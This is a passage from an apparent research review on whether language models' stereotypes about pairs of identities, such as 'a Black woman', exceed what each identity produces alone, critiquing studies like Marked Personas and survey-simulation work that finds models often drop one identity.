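Language models often describe Latina women as curvy, Asian women as delicate and Black women as resilient. It is much less certain that these themes appear only when a prompt names both identities. The best-known evidence comes from *Marked Personas* by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), but every prompt in that study names two identities, so it has no single-identity baselines. Even with baselines, the comparison would be difficult because a model often adds a second identity when the prompt names only one.

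### Marked and unmarked identities

Linguists call a form marked if it has something added that sets it apart from a default. English plurals are marked with an "-s", for example, while singular nouns are unmarked. Cheng and colleagues trace how scholars extended the idea to people. Waugh noted in 1982 that American texts usually leave out a White person's race but often mention other people's, and that men tend to be the default gender. Speakers mention what differs from the default, and listeners assume the default for whatever is left out.

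A model may have learned to treat "a woman" as a White woman and "a Black person" as a Black man, as Ghavami and Peplau's participants seem to have done. The single-identity baselines would then be results for two other pairs, so comparing "a Black woman" with them wouldn't show what either identity brings out alone.

### Which identities do models fill in?

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. In this study, 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 characteristics, such as "non-binary" or "low income", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Three models, two of them also among the 23, then read each story and recorded the character's gender, religion, region of origin and 16 other attributes. The researchers labelled 30 stories by hand and agreed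 with the recorded values 86.5% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the models had answered "unknown".

The characters' region of origin depended heavily on the language of the prompt. For six of the languages, the table shows the two most common regions and the percentage of characters from each, counting only characters whose region the models could identify.

| Prompt language | Most common region | Second most common |
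| --- | --- | --- |
| English | South or Central America, 37.4 | North America, 33.3 |
| French | Europe, 31.1 | Northern Africa, 24.1 |
| Spanish | South or Central America, 66.7 | Europe, 9.3 |
| Arabic | Middle East, 47.5 | Northern Africa, 24.9 |
| Chinese | Eastern Asia, 46.9 | North America, 17.4 |
| Hindi | Southern Asia, 83.6 | North America, 2.7 |

The English row is surprising if one expects a White American default. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to represent Americans of Latin American origin more often. Markedness could also explain part of it, since a writer is more likely to mention that a character comes from Mexico than from Ohio. The models that read the stories recorded a region only if the story mentioned one, so many North American characters may be among the unknowns, which the table leaves out. The prompt also asked for the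 character's ethnicity, origin and immigration status, so the stories probably contain more of these details than ordinary stories would.

These figures pool all the prompts in a language, so they don't show the default for "a woman". The study also didn't record race. But the figures make it unsafe to assume that current models fill in the same identities as the American texts Waugh described.

The default gender also varies between models, even those from the same company. In a summary of the project, Le Jeune and colleagues report that about 60% of characters from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were women, while about 60% from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini were men. The same request for a story about "a Black person" might therefore produce mostly Black women from one model and mostly Black men from the other, so the additive prediction for "a Black woman" would have a different baseline for each model.

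### When one label brings another with it

Some labels make a particular second identity much more likely. Le Jeune and colleagues measure this with lift, the rate of an attribute in stories with a given label divided by its rate overall:

$$\text{lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

The analysis kept only statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. In ten of the 23 models, characters described in the prompt as high-income were Jewish at least twice as often as characters in general. In all 23, non-binary characters worked in the arts disproportionately often.

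The results for Christians show how this can mislead. The researchers expected models to produce fewer harmful associations about Christians in languages where Christianity is the default religion, but found more in all seven of those languages. Their explanation is that models associate "Christian" with a narrower group, which in English is working-class immigrants from Latin America, and apply the stereotypes about that group. For example, twelve models disproportionately often described Christian characters as having little education. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate stereotypes about Christians from stereotypes about the narrower group.

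If this explanation is right, a stereotype about a pair can already appear when the prompt names only one of the identities. Adding "Latin American" to "a Christian" would then change the output little, and a researcher comparing the two prompts would conclude that the pair has no themes of its own.

### How Marked Personas finds its words

Cheng and colleagues wanted to find stereotypes without deciding in advance what to look for. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write "personas", short descriptions of an imagined person, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and non-binary person). Each model wrote 90 personas for each of the 15 combinations, 15 for each of six prompt wordings, for a total of 2,700 across both models. Both models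 are now several generations old.

GPT-4's persona of an Asian woman has a "petite frame" that is "both elegant and unassuming" and lets her avoid drawing attention, while its persona of a White man has pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen.

To turn such impressions into a measurement, the researchers used a statistic that political scientists had developed for comparing the vocabulary of two groups of speakers. For a given word, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be its counts in two sets of texts, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the total number of words in each set. Let $\alpha$ be the word's count in a background collection, here the other personas, and $\alpha_0$ the size of that collection. The difference in log-odds is

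$$\delta = \ln\frac{y_1+\alpha}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha} - \ln\frac{y_2+\alpha}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha}$$

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a score:

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_1+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{y_2+\alpha}}}$$

The background counts keep rare words from dominating the results. In an invented example, "petite" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Asian women and 5 times in 20,000 words about White people. It is therefore 16 times as frequent in the first set. The word also appears 20 times in a background of 50,000 words, and the formula reduces the ratio to about 2.8. The score is 4.3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96.

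For a single group, such as Black people, the method compares all personas of that group with all White personas. For a pair, such as Black women, a word counts as distinctive if it scores above 1.96 in two separate comparisons, one with all White personas and one with all personas of men. White people and men are the reference groups because the researchers regard them as the unmarked defaults in English-language web text.

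### The themes it found

For Latina women, GPT-4's distinctive words included "vibrant", "curves", "curvaceous" and "rhythm". Cheng and colleagues link these words to tropicalism, which portrays Latin Americans through brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music, and sexualises the women. For Asian women, they link "petite", "smooth" and "almond-shaped" to Western media portrayals of these women as exotic and submissive. GPT-4's descriptions of Middle Eastern women mentioned hijabs, abayas and modesty.

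Generated descriptions of Black women used the words "strength" and "resilience". The researchers link these words to the Strong Black Woman archetype, which other studies associate with psychological distress and poor health. They object that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.

None of the words in the main lists is negative according to VADER, and GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 on VADER's scale from −1 to 1. A sentiment test would therefore have flagged little. The pattern was similar when the models wrote 30 stories for each group. The only distinctive words for White people and men, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop", while stories about women of colour featured "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard".

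Ma, Chiang and colleagues, who later ran their own test, object that single words are hard to interpret and that prompts asking for a self-description mostly produce descriptions of appearance. The first objection seems weaker to me, since "curvaceous" needs little context. The second is important because a pair could have themes about work or family that these prompts would rarely bring out.

### Do the words belong to the pair?

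Cheng and colleagues' full word lists for GPT-4 don't support their claim that the personas for pairs contain words that don't appear for gender or race alone. The lists for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women contain 56 distinctive words in total, and all but one also appear in the list for women or the list for the racial or ethnic group. For example, "curvaceous" is in the list for women, and "rhythm" is in the list for Latine people. The exception is "prints", for Black women.

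However, this doesn't show that the themes come from one identity. The list for women pools the personas of Black, Asian, Latina, Middle Eastern and White women, rather than using prompts that said "a woman". A word that is common for only one of these groups can therefore enter the list, which is presumably why it includes "latina", "hijab" and "almond-shaped". Likewise, "petite" could be in the list for Asian people entirely because of the personas of Asian women.

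The test for pairs has a related weakness, since a word can pass it without any interaction between the two identities. The list for Black women includes "African", which presumably reflects only race, and "her", which presumably reflects only gender. "African" passes because it is rare in White personas and because only a fifth of the men's personas are about Black men. "Her" passes because White personas include men and non-binary people. A test for reshaping would compare a pair with each of its own identities rather than with the two default groups.

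So the study doesn't show whether the themes are absent from one-identity descriptions or only more frequent for the pair. The closest evidence is for "resilience" and "resilient", which appeared mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour, and in under 10% of personas for many other groups. If those other groups include both Black men and White women, this is roughly the pattern we would expect from a theme specific to the pair. The personas are public, so anyone could calculate the interaction between race and gender from the four groups of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. But that wouldn't show what the models write about "a Black person" with no gender given.

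Siddique and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a character's group from the profiles that models wrote for names like Kazuyo. They argue that the pair is more complex than the sum of its parts, because some features helped the classifier identify gender and ethnicity together but not either one alone. Their example is sexual orientation in Claude 3 Opus's profiles. Leaving it out lowered accuracy for the pair by 0.6 percentage points, or two of the 360 test profiles.

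The classifier's overall accuracy also doesn't suggest strong themes specific to pairs. For GPT-4o's profiles, it identified the ethnicity 38.6% of the time and the gender 93.9% of the time. If errors on the two were unrelated, predicting them separately would get both right about 36% of the time. When the classifier predicted the pair directly, it was right 33.3% of the time, and it also fell short of the equivalent estimate for each of the other three models. But it had only about 21 training profiles for each of the 40 groups, which may have been too few to learn what distinguishes a pair.

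### The comparison with human writers

Cheng and colleagues checked whether some of these themes are simply what anyone writes when asked to describe a stranger. They compared the models' personas with texts from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and then imagined themselves as a member of the other group. The models' personas contained more words from Ghavami and Peplau's lists of stereotypes about Black and White people than the human texts did.

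From the list of words for Black stereotypes, the models used only those that sound positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". They never used 11 others, including "violent", "lazy" and "uneducated", while the human writers used a wider range. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from this list than its Black personas did, because it described White men as tall and athletic too.

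The human writers' instructions mentioned only race, while the models' prompts mentioned race and gender. Some of the extra stereotypes could therefore come from the second identity, but the study has no race-only personas to show how many.

### Combinations scored by sentiment

An older study, *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, 2021), did include one-identity prompts. It tested eight early models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo (an open imitation of GPT-3). The prompts were 280 sentence openings that described people with up to three labels for gender, religion and disability, from "A person" to "An atheist woman with OCD". Each model wrote 100 continuations of each opening, and a classifier scored how positive the continuations were.

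Five pairs scored significantly lower than both of their single labels: "a Hindu man", "a Muslim man", "a Muslim woman", "a disabled man" and "an autistic woman". No pair scored higher than both. Among combinations of three labels, 19 scored lower than each label alone and two scored higher. Judging from the study's percentages, it tested about 60 pairs and 216 three-label combinations, so more than nine in ten of each scored neither lower nor higher than all of their single labels.

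The low-scoring combinations were mostly made of low-scoring labels, and Magee and colleagues conclude that one can largely infer the bias for a combination from the bias for its parts. Only "a blind Hindu woman" and "a deaf Hindu woman" scored lower than all the individual labels and pairs they contain. Because the design includes "A person", the researchers could have predicted each pair's score by adding the effects of its two labels, but they compared pairs only with their parts.

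Sentiment can't reveal a new theme, so the researchers also looked at the most common topics for three of the combinations. Continuations for "a blind Muslim man" were about attacks, police and mosques, and disability wasn't among the main words. Those for "a Jewish woman with quadriplegia" mentioned hospitals, husbands and Israel. For "a Buddhist person with Down syndrome", the topics included meditation, family and disability. These themes seem to come from one identity or a mixture of both, and none clearly needs the combination. But three examples are few, and the researchers didn't run the same analysis on the single labels.

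In 2021, Kirk and colleagues used regressions with interaction terms to study the occupations that GPT-2 gave to people with different combinations of identities. These terms can detect when the effect of a pair differs from the two identities' separate effects combined, but only for the occupations in the regression. They would miss a recurring theme such as remarks about hair.

### Stereotypes supplied by the model under test

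One could instead start from stereotypes known to be specific to combinations of identities. In *Intersectional Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Ma, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for widely held stereotypes about combinations of race, age, religion, gender, politics and disability. Its answers included the "Angry Black Woman". The researchers then had ChatGPT remove any stereotype that also applied to a broader group, and checked the rest themselves. This left an average of 4.53 stereotypes for each of 106 combinations and none for the other 1,183.

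Human validators then reviewed the list. For 80.21% of the stereotypes, at least two of three validators agreed that the stereotype was specific to the combination. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could state such stereotypes when asked, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers had already filtered the list to keep the specific ones.

The study then tested GPT-3 and ChatGPT with questions related to the listed stereotypes. ChatGPT wrote ten life stories for each combination, and each model answered the questions in the role of each person. The score is the share of the ten answers that fall into the most common category, minus the share expected by chance. If seven of ten answers to a two-choice question are the same, the score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

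ChatGPT therefore supplied the stereotypes, filtered them, invented the people and answered the test questions. A stereotype that it failed or refused to generate could not enter the data, so the 1,183 empty combinations are not evidence that models lack stereotypes about those groups. The life stories may also have contained stereotypes, which would make the answers look more uniform. Because the list of stereotypes was fixed before the test, the test couldn't reveal a theme missing from it.

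The score is also biased upward. Ten random answers to a two-choice question would score about 0.12 on average, because one answer usually comes up more than five times. Ma and colleagues then took the highest score for each combination, which raises it further. Consistent answers score high whether or not they are the stereotyped ones. The results show that models often give uniform answers for some combinations, but the test has no single-identity baselines, so it can't show that the combination is the reason.

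### Have the themes survived in newer models?

In 2025, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* applied the method *Marked Personas* used to find distinctive words to five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. It used the same 15 groups and asked the models for self-descriptions and social media biographies. The table compares some distinctive words from the two studies. Those from 2025 are among the ten most frequent in the self-descriptions.

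| Group | GPT-4, 2023 | Five open models, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | strength, resilience, crown, coily | strength, resilience, justice, ancestors |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, almond-shaped, silky | petite, delicate, almond-shaped, heritage |
| Latina or Hispanic women | vibrant, curves, curvaceous, rhythm | vibrant, proud, warm, heritage |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, headscarf | faith, heritage, warmth, independent |

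The later study found the same themes for Black and Asian women. For Hispanic women, pride and warmth replaced words about bodies in the top ten, though a sexualised word could still be common without ranking that high. For Middle Eastern women, faith and independence replaced clothing. The earlier words were also positive on the surface, so these changes are not clearly a shift towards praise. They may not be a trend over time either, because the two studies used different companies' models and different prompts.

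The 2025 lists also help show which themes are specific to a pair. "Resilience" was in the top ten for Black women, Black men and Black non-binary people. The lists for Black women and Black men also shared "african", "strength", "rich" and "justice", though the women's list had "daughter" and "sister" where the men's had "son" and "brother". In these models, resilience therefore looks like a theme about Black people in general, contrary to what the GPT-4 personas suggested.

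"Petite" and "delicate" are better candidates for themes that only the pair brings out. They were in the top ten words for Asian women but for none of the other 14 groups, including Asian men and White women. This fits reshaping when the comparison is with other pairs. Like the original study, the 2025 study has no prompt for "an Asian person" or "a woman", so it can't show whether naming just one of these identities would also produce the words.

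The 23 models in StereoTales are newer, and every one produced associations that most human raters considered harmful, from about 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. Stereotyped stories were still common in 2026 when the prompt named one identity. StereoTales didn't test pairs, but it has the single-identity stories that Marked Personas lacks. Adding prompts for "an Asian woman" and "a person" in the same 36 situations, and recording themes as well as demographic attributes, would show whether the theme of delicacy comes from one label or needs both.

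## Do models act on both identities or drop one?

A second identity can change a stereotype only if the model uses it. A model might give nearly the same answer about "a Black Republican" as about "a Republican", in which case party would dominate race. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that something close to this happens when models imitate survey respondents. The evidence is less one-sided for two other tasks, rating offensive comments and recommending films, and both identities clearly affect the ratings of offensive comments.

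### Imitating survey respondents

The real answers came from 15 Pew Research Center surveys of its American Trends Panel, run between 2017 and 2021 on topics such as crime, religion and the economy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos described people by one, two or three of seven features: age, gender, race, income, education, religion and political party. For each question, they asked a model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people who fitted the description across the answer options. They then compared the percentages with the real answers of every subgroup that had at least 20 respondents. The eight models ranged from three small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested on two of the 15 surveys.

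One question asked how much people worry about paying their bills. These are the real answers, in percent:

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 34 | 40 | 26 |
| Respondents earning $100,000 or more | 12 | 43 | 45 |

Real high earners' answers differ from the population's by −22, +3 and +19 points, so 22% of them would have to change their answer to match it. A model's simulated shift is the difference between its answers for "high earner" and for "average American". GPT-4o-mini's shift for high earners went in roughly the right direction but was 2.5 times too large. On a question about job worries, it gave identical answers for Hispanic respondents and the average American, although 23% of real Hispanic respondents would have to change their answer to match the population.

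### Errors as tracers

A model's error for a group is the difference between its simulated percentages and the real ones. Each feature tends to produce its own pattern of errors, so the researchers used these patterns to infer which features the model had relied on when the prompt named two.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's errors on the bills question are −10, 0 and +10 points for high earners, and 0, +10 and −10 for Black respondents. If the model uses both identities, its errors for Black high earners should resemble the sum, which is −10, +10 and 0. If it ignores race, they should resemble its errors for high earners.

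The second prediction is only approximate. A model that ignored race would give Black high earners the same answers it gives all high earners, but the two groups' real answers differ, so the model's errors would differ too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos show that the difference hardly matters, because a single feature typically shifts real answers by 4 to 9 points, while the models' errors for pairs average 24 to 35.

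In 78.4% of the combinations of pair and question for GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two single-feature patterns was closer in direction to the observed errors than the sum of the two patterns was. For the other seven models, the share ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%.

These percentages need calibrating, because the single features have an unfair advantage. Two of them compete against one sum, and when their errors point in similar directions, random variation can decide the winner. The researchers therefore built artificial pairs from GPT-4o-mini's real single-feature errors, adding noise taken from the differences between repeated runs. When the artificial errors were exactly the sum, a single feature still won 40.3% of the time. When they came from one feature only, it won 84.3%. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore 87% of the way from true addition to pure collapse:

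$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} \approx 0.87$$

When they calibrated each model with its own noise, the results ranged from 83% to 95% of the way.

No single case is strong evidence. The winner was usually ahead by a tiny margin, and even a random unrelated feature's errors pointed in much the same direction as the pair's, because a model's errors for every group include its error for the population as a whole. After the prediction was corrected for that error, the results were still 80% to 95% of the way to collapse. The comparison also can't distinguish a feature the model dropped entirely from one it gave very little weight.

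Adding a third feature made little difference. The sum of all three features was the best match in 7.8% to 10% of cases, compared with an expected 67.2% under true addition and 6.6% under pure collapse. A pair of features was the best match in most of the remaining cases, and a single feature was the best match in about a third of all cases.

### Real subgroups are nearly additive

The tracer method assumes that real opinions combine additively, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on the survey data. They fitted each pair's shift as a weighted combination of the two single shifts:

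$$s_{AB} \approx \alpha\, s_A + \beta\, s_B$$

If opinions added exactly, both weights would be 1. For real subgroups, the median weights were both 0.95. Pairs also differed from the population by about as much as the sum predicts, or very slightly less, so on average belonging to both groups had no extra effect.

Even when the effects of each identity on opinion simply add up, subgroups defined by more features differ more from the population. After correction for sampling noise, the squared distance from the population's answers was 2.5 times as large for three features as for one. The averages could also hide individual pairs of identities whose members hold opinions that neither group predicts. The researchers note that the result doesn't contradict Crenshaw's account of intersectionality.

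The same kind of fit for the models gave weights with a median total of about 1, compared with 1.83 for people. The larger of the models' two weights typically made up 88% of the total. Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe this as an identity budget of nearly two identities' worth of weight for people and one for models.

The contrast between 1.83 and 1 is partly an artefact, because the fit used shifts for people but errors for models. Suppose a model's errors for two features are equally large and consist of a shared population error plus a part specific to each feature, all at right angles to one another. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two features' errors. A model that combined the features perfectly would then have a total weight of

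$$\alpha + \beta = \frac{2}{1 + c},$$

which is 2 if the errors have nothing in common but close to 1 if they are nearly identical. So a total of 1 doesn't by itself show that the model dropped anything. However, GPT-4o-mini's total was still 1.02 in the cases where the cosine was below 0.3, and there perfect addition would give at least 1.5.

A fairer comparison uses shifts for both. The sum then beat the better single feature in 44.4% of cases for real people, close to the 49.3% that perfect addition would give with the same sampling noise. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum did better in 9.3% of cases, compared with the 29.7% that perfect addition would give. The model therefore probably underuses one of the two features, even if the "budget" figure overstates how neatly it does so.

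Dropping a feature hardly affected accuracy, because the models' answers for single features were already poor. GPT-4o-mini's answers for pairs were off by 23.8 points on average. Adding up its own single-feature answers gave an error of 24.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the real single-feature answers. Training a model to combine features would therefore not make its simulated respondents much more realistic unless its answers for single features also improved.

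### Which identity gets dropped?

When the models kept only one feature, they rarely did better than chance at keeping the one that matters more to the question. The feature they kept had the larger effect on real opinion in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

However, the models consistently favored some types of identity over others. Across the five models with full data, race was kept 9.5 percentage points less often than its effect on real opinion would justify, religion 5 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. The models under-used race on all 15 topics, including a survey about racial issues.

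GPT-4o-mini kept the minority labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish 19 to 23 points less often than it should have, while it kept "White" 16 points more often and "Protestant" 6 points more often than it should have. The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also used race too little. Their shortfalls were 6.2 and 8.0 points, compared with 7.3 for the older models on the same two surveys.

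In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found a similar weakness with much longer profiles. They gave 14 models up to 15 demographic facts about each respondent, along with the respondent's answers to other questions. The models made groups look more alike than they are, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. The study didn't test pairs of identities, but it suggests that the problem with race and religion isn't limited to one way of writing the prompt.

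These results suggest that a model prompted with "a Black woman" would be more likely to drop "Black" than "woman". The older embedding studies suggested the opposite, but they measured associations between words, not a model's answers.

### Is instruction tuning responsible?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether instruction tuning, which discourages offensive output, is the reason models neglect race and religion. They compared three conditions using Llama-3.1-8B: the base model completing a document of survey records, the tuned model completing the same document, and the tuned model answering in its usual chat format.

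The base model already dropped race 10.8 points more often than it should have. Tuning changed this gap by 0.6 points, and the chat format changed it by 0.0. The gap for religion was 5.3 points in the base model and also barely changed. The test could reliably detect changes of about 5.9 points for race and 2.7 points for religion, so tuning might have had an effect smaller than these, but it can't account for most of the pattern.

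Mistral-7B gave similar results on two surveys, with shortfalls of 7.3 points for race and 3.6 for religion before tuning. The religion result is weak because the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.3 points, which is more than the entire shortfall. Outsiders can't run the comparison on closed models such as GPT-5.5.

Other evidence on tuning is mixed. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used prompts that named a demographic group and an occupation, tuning generally raised the models' expertise scores but left the order of the groups much the same. In *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with race-coded personas, one of the three models showed reduced racial differences but kept its stereotypes about class and gender. The study suggests that the model's developers may have targeted race specifically. Some models may therefore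 neglect race because of the text they learned from, and others because of later training.

### Asking the model to use both

In the survey task, telling the models to integrate both identities didn't help, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning. A single feature won in 79.4% of GPT-4o-mini's cases with the normal prompt, 79.5% with the instruction to integrate both identities, and 79.0% with step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning, so these prompts may have made the problem slightly worse.

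The order of the features and the output format didn't explain the result either. When the researchers reversed the order, Gemma-2-9B kept the same feature in 76% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%. They also tested two other formats, having models answer as one person at a time and reading the probabilities of the answer options directly. Across all three formats, the answers followed a single feature in 75.3% to 83.4% of cases.

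This is good evidence that one identity dominates in simulated opinions, at least for multiple-choice questions from American surveys of 2017 to 2021. It is much weaker evidence about stereotypes in free text. A model could ignore race when estimating how many people worry about their bills and still give a Black woman in a story a troubled childhood and endless resilience. A story also contains many details, so one identity can shape the plot while the other shapes the character's appearance. Audits in which models rate people's traits mostly find that the effects of the two identities add together.

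### Both identities count in ratings of offensiveness

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested 23 open models as judges, including 11 in both base and tuned versions. In one task, a model rated how offensive Reddit comments were from the perspective of, for example, a woman, a Black person or a Black woman. We can use the paper's published averages to compare pairs of identities directly with single ones.

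The table shows how much each profile changed the average rating (from 0 to 100) compared with a prompt that gave no profile. Each prediction is the sum of the changes for the two identities when each was named alone.

| Profile | Tuned models, predicted | Tuned models, observed | Base models, predicted | Base models, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black woman | +11.9 | +10.4 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
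| Black man | +7.6 | +6.3 | −3.9 | −1.1 |
| Asian woman | +4.9 | +4.3 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Asian man | +0.6 | +0.1 | −7.5 | −4.1 |
| White woman | +1.3 | +0.5 | −9.6 | −4.9 |
| White man | −3.0 | −2.5 | −11.4 | −6.8 |

For every pair, the tuned models' ratings came within 1.5 points of the additive prediction. "Black" alone raised their ratings by 8.0 points and "woman" alone by 3.9, which predicts an increase of 11.9 for "Black woman". The actual increase was 10.4, more than for either identity alone but slightly less than the sum.

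The effects of the two identities look much less additive in base models, probably because almost any profile lowered these models' ratings. Adding the effects of two single identities counts this general drop twice. Comparing profiles with each other removes it and shows that both identities still had an effect. The gap between "woman" and "man" was 1.8 points when the profile gave no race and 1.9 to 2.3 points when it did. The gap between "Black" and "White" was 7.5 points when the profile gave no gender and about 6 when it did.

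In the tuned models, the Black–White gap kept at least 83% of its size when the profile also named a gender, and the gender gap kept at least 70% when the profile also named a race. These are averages, so a model might still drop race for some comments and gender for others. But if it kept only one identity each time, the two gaps couldn't both stay this close to full size.

Using both identities didn't make the tuned models more accurate. Real women rated the comments almost the same as the average person did, but the label "woman" raised the models' ratings by 3.9 points. Real Black women's ratings were 6.1 points above average, but the label "Black woman" changed the models' ratings by 10.4 points. Of all the profiles, "Black woman" moved the tuned models' offensiveness ratings furthest from those of the group it named, while base models' ratings generally moved closer to those of the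 groups they were imitating. Instruction tuning is a possible source of this difference, according to the study.

That doesn't contradict the survey result for Llama and Mistral, because tuning might change what a model assumes about each of two identities without changing their relative influence. The task probably matters too, because a reader's race is more obviously relevant to judging offence than to answering a question about research funding. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), age improved agreement with people more than any other attribute in a task about emotions, and the ranking of attributes differed between models. There may be no general answer to which identity dominates.

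### Film recommendations for Black women

The prompts in the studies so far state the identities outright. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) only hinted at them in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote conversations in which the user mentioned things associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, and then asked for five film recommendations. Conversations about two identities contained two cues for each identity. GPT-4o then labelled whether each film was associated with a racial group and whether it was associated with a gender.

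In Llama-3-8B, the two identities affected each other. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of labelled films compared with a neutral conversation. Each row covers 50 conversations.

| Cues in the conversation | Films associated with a race | Films associated with a gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, female | +21.6 | +2.8 |
| Black, male | +0.4 | +14.0 |
| Asian, female | +12.0 | +14.4 |
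| Asian, male | −1.2 | +11.2 |
| White, female | −4.8 | +8.0 |
| White, male | −9.2 | +11.6 |

Black female users got about one extra race-associated film in every list of five, but almost no extra gender-associated ones. For Black male users, the pattern was reversed. The dominant identity therefore differed between the two groups, which couldn't happen if race and gender had a fixed ranking.

A list of five films may exaggerate this kind of dominance. A film can carry both labels, but many carry only one, so adding films about Black life tends to leave fewer places for films associated with women. In five of the six groups, lists with more films of one kind had fewer of the other. A story isn't limited to a set number of themes. The recommendations may also follow the topic of the conversation rather than a guess about the user, since someone who has just discussed Kwanzaa might reasonably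 get films about Black culture.

The result also doesn't generalise well. Yan and colleagues tested 405 contrasts of this kind across five models, and 12 were statistically significant. Six were in Qwen3-14B, five in Llama-3-8B, one in Phi-4, and none in Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B.

They also compared conversations containing both cues with the additive prediction from single-cue and neutral conversations. In this stricter test, they found no significant interactions in 90 comparisons for the first identity in each pair and three in 90 for the second, all in Mistral-7B. The results of the two tests can be reconciled because each contrast in the earlier test combines four of the interactions measured in the stricter one. Four interactions of about 4 points each, too small to detect separately, could produce the 17-point contrast behind the race column in Llama.

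Yan and colleagues report a much larger departure from addition when they compare the films' plot descriptions. In three models, two cues together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. Part of this shortfall may arise because the sum counts the general effect of any edit twice. The film labels, which the researchers corrected for the neutral conversation, show almost no shortfall.

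### Is the missing identity still inside the model?

A model that drops an identity from its answer may not have represented it internally, or may have represented it without using it. Yan and colleagues looked for each cue in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In Llama-3-8B, the change caused by a race cue and a gender cue together resembled a weighted sum of the changes each cue caused alone, with average weights of 0.84 and 0.80. Both cues were therefore present in the activations, even though the model's recommendations sometimes favoured one.

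Explaining the combined change with two cues instead of one raised the average fit from 0.44 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit improved in all 6,185 of the researchers' measurements, but this is weaker evidence, since adding a second cue can never make the fit worse.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured the distances between Mistral-7B's internal representations of stated identity pairs, such as "Asian and Hindu", and checked whether groups that gave similar answers in real surveys were close together. For pairs that combined age and party, distance matched opinion fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. For pairs that combined race and religion, the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3 and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

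Yet the model made little use of even what it had encoded well. Replacing both identities in the prompt brought its answers closer to the new group's real answers by less than 2% of its total error, or 3.9% in the tuned version. The measure counts only movement toward those real answers, so the model's answers might have changed more without becoming more accurate.

Longer descriptions may further blur the differences between personas. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell from 14.4 to 9.8. Because the study starts with two attributes, it doesn't test the effect of going from one identity to two.

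## How much interaction remains once the separate effects are subtracted?

Both identities in a prompt can affect a model's output without their combination having any additional effect. In the largest test of this, Rahul and colleagues subtracted the separate effect of each identity from the ratings that language models gave to invented Indian personas, and found few interactions. Two smaller studies from 2026, one about jokes and the other about who should benefit from a policy, found clearer interactions in some models.

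### The personas and the ratings

A short everyday scene mentions all six of a persona's attributes. In one scene, people are waiting for a ferry, and the text describes a woman from the Kamma caste as a young adult, lower middle class, lesbian and Hindu. The model then rates, from 1 to 5, how much it agrees that she is "the life of the party".

Fifty of the 82 items measure the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), and the others measure enjoyment of thinking, concern for others, anxiety and depression. The researchers tested 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ratings are simpler than stories, but they show directly which traits a model attributes to a group.

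The researchers' screen measures how far each pair lies from its additive prediction. They ran it once on nine scale scores, such as the total for anxiety, and once on the answers to individual items, which carry more information.

### What the screen flagged

On scale scores, the screen flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) per open model and 11 in DeepSeek. On individual items, it flagged an average of 55 (7.5%) per open model and 56 in DeepSeek. The common criterion, which flags a pair that lies farther from the average than each of its parts, flagged 52 pairs per open model on scale scores, even with a significance test. Only about nine of those were among the 22 that the screen flagged.

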